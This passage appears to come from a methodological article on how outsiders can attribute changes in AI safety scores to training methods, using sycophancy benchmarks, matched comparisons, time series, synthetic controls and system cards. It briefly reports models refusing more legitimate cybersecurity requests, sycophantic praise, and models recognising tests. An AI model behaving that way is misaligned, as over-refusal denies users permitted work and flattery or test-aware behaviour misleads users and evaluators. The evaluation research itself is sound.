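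Even if the trends were parallel, the 0.30 could not be attributed to a known safety method, because Keough identifies no method that Google used on Pro but not on Flash, and claims no mechanism. If Google used the same new method on both lines, the subtraction removes the shared effect and leaves only any extra effect on Pro. A larger gain in Pro's general capability could also produce the same figure.

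The result also depends on which prompts go into the average. On prompts demanding praise, with no added instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.15 and the two Gemini 3.0 Pro variants scored 3.19 and 3.29. Flash fell from 3.66 to 2.64. Flash therefore improved by 1.02 points and Pro by 0.86 to 0.96, so Pro no longer shows the larger gain. Part of the overall difference may come from how the models respond to the added instructions.

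The difference also depends on whether the drop is measured in points or as a proportion, because scores can't go below 1 and Pro started further above that limit. If Pro's score had fallen by the same proportion as Flash's, instead of by the same number of points, its expected score would have been 1.70 instead of 1.76, and the difference would shrink to 0.24.

Finally, the judge was Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which also had the lowest sycophancy score. Keough found no sign that the judge favoured its own generation, but couldn't rule out bias towards its own answers.

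### Matching on capability

Another approach is to compare the safety scores of an old and a new model of equal capability from the same developer. This assumes that the models have the same relevant abilities and that only their safety training differs in ways that affect the score. The outsider needs results for both models on the same capability tests, including some that resemble the safety tasks.

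Averaged over the five software packages in V3AST-Bench, Qwen3.7-Max passed 91% of the harmless twins but caused harm on 74% of the eligible risky tasks. The newer Qwen3.8-27B passed 92% of the twins and caused harm on 47% of the risky tasks. Greater capability is unlikely to explain this 27-point drop, because the older model has better published results on several general benchmarks. Feng and colleagues think post-training is important here, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of changes in the pretraining data. Since both models passed more than 90% of the twins, the test may also miss differences in ability that affect whether a model notices danger.

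Old and new models of equal capability are easiest to find below the frontier, because no old model is as capable as a developer's best new one. Suppose the invented developer also released a small model with the new recipe but only the old level of capability. That model would score 90. An outsider could see that the recipe adds 30 points to a weak model, but would overestimate its effect on the flagship, which is 15 points.

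### Comparing with developers that did not adopt a method

Suppose the invented developer announces its new recipe, and a second developer makes the same capability gain without it. The first developer's score rises by 35 points and the second's by 20. The 15-point difference is the correct answer for the stronger model, because the second developer's gain represents what capability alone would have added.

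The comparison requires parallel trends between the developers, scores from before and after the method's adoption, and reliable information about who used the method and when. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) meets these requirements. Change.org introduced an AI writing tool in some regions before others, so the study could compare petitions week by week in places with and without it.

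AI developers often don't announce their methods, so a developer that seems not to have adopted the new recipe may be using something similar. If the second developer had added a method that raised its score by 8 points, its total rise would be 28 points, and the estimated effect of the new recipe would fall from 15 points to 7. The first developer may also have revised its pretraining data in the same release, and the estimate would then include the effect of that change.

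Researchers can sometimes work around unknown training dates. *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026), a study of AI's effect on electricity demand, measured changes in the periods before and after each release date because the exact training dates were unknown. It also used changes well before a release to check for parallel trends. This works because electricity use continues between releases. A safety score usually exists only for the finished model, so there is no similar record of the months before its release.

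### Trends and synthetic controls

An interrupted time series uses a developer's own history as the comparison. Let t be the number of the release, t₀ the first release with the new method, and D a variable that is 0 before the method and 1 from then on:

S = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − t₀)

The coefficient c is the immediate jump in the safety score, and d is the change in its trend. The design assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at t₀. It needs many measurements before and after t₀. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) looks for changes in Wikipedia after generative AI became popular. It could use monthly data from a 25-year history, with different parts of the site as comparison groups.

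If a model family has four releases, two before the method and two after, the four coefficients fit any scores perfectly and leave no way to estimate the error. With fewer releases, the answer depends on the chosen baseline. For Gemini Flash, the line through the first two generations predicts a sycophancy score of 1.99 for Gemini 3.0. The actual score of 1.53 is 0.46 better than that prediction, 0.18 better than the previous release and 0.10 worse than the one before it.

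A synthetic control replaces the single comparison developer with a weighted average of several, chosen to match the adopter's earlier scores. It assumes that a mixture that matched in the past would have continued to match, and that none of the developers in it adopted the method. Suppose the invented developer's last two releases scored 50 and then 60, and three other developers have these scores on the same test:

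| Developer | Two releases ago | Last release | New release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 50 | 60 | 95 |
| A | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 68 |

An equal mixture of A and B matches the adopter's history exactly and predicts a new score of 80, so the method appears to add 15 points. Developer C alone also matches that history exactly but predicts 68, so by that comparison the method appears to add 27 points. A longer history could show which comparison is better.

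*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) combines this weighting with difference-in-differences, in case workers in exposed and less exposed occupations were not on parallel trends before ChatGPT. That study could follow many occupations every month, but there are far fewer comparable AI developers, and they tend to adopt new methods at around the same time.

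Extending a comparison back to earlier releases is difficult because developers retire old models. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared three OpenAI models, two of which were already deprecated but still available through OpenAI's API. Once a developer withdraws a model completely, outsiders can rescore its saved answers but can't run new tests on it. This is a particular problem when researchers discover an unexpected failure and design a test for it.

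### What system cards say about causes

System cards are the other main source for outsiders, and regularly compare a model with its predecessor. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports broadly better capabilities than earlier models and an overall rate of misaligned behaviour about as low as that of Opus 4.5, though misaligned behaviour increased in some areas. The capability gains could have had no effect on the overall rate, or they could have raised it while new safety training lowered it.

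The pattern of results sometimes suggests whether a safety gain came from safety training or general capability. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. If it had only become better at telling the two apart, both kinds of error should have fallen. A training change that made it quicker to refuse seems more likely, although the card's figures can't confirm this.

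Part of the same card's evidence for better resistance to prompt injection comes from a new benchmark, and Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 uses some cybersecurity tests that did not appear in earlier cards. New tests are often necessary as models outgrow the old ones, but an outsider needs scores from the same test across releases to estimate a trend.

Cards sometimes identify a cause. In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports worse responses in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and says that updates to the system prompt on its website largely fixed them. Anthropic planned to address the problem through training in later releases. An outsider who tested the model without that system prompt could therefore find a regression that most users of the website wouldn't see. OpenAI's card for Astra lists several plausible causes but no separate tests of them. Anthropic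 tested a cause in its experiment with extra alignment environments for Mythos 5, but published the experiment only after the model's release.

Outside reviewers have questioned some of the comparisons in these cards. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates test recognition and relies heavily on evaluators from the same model family, which may share the tested model's assumptions. The review claims that some conclusions are more confident than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on an earlier card, criticizes Anthropic for describing several tests as informative but withholding their results.

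### Disclosures that would allow a check

Developers could make attributions much easier to check by publishing five kinds of information:

- **Old-recipe results.** The most useful figure is the new model's score with the previous safety recipe, which is 80 for the invented developer. If retraining the flagship costs too much, the developer could publish the same comparison for a smaller model, or for the last stages of training only.
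- **Ablations.** Developers should report what happens when they remove each major method, how many training runs they did, and how capability and refusals of harmless requests changed. They should include methods that made no difference, since reporting only the successes would exaggerate the contribution of safety training.
- **Unchanged tests.** Each card should include a fixed set of items on which the developer has rerun the old model under the new model's conditions, along with a fresh set. Results for each item would let outsiders count improvements and regressions separately. If publication would let developers train on the items, an independent tester could keep them private.
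- **Dates of adoption.** A record of which releases used each method, including the smaller models in a family, would show who can serve as a comparison. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends a similar record for AI systems that improve themselves, listing what each version inherits from its parent.
- **Access to old releases.** Researchers need to be able to run a new test on an old model, even after the developer has stopped selling it.

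Adoption dates would probably be the easiest to publish, since a developer could name a type of method without explaining how it works. An old-recipe result is harder to verify, because only the developer can run the model that produced it. Outsiders could still rerun the two released models on the same test. If their scores were very different from the developer's, they would have good reason to doubt the unreleased model's score as well.
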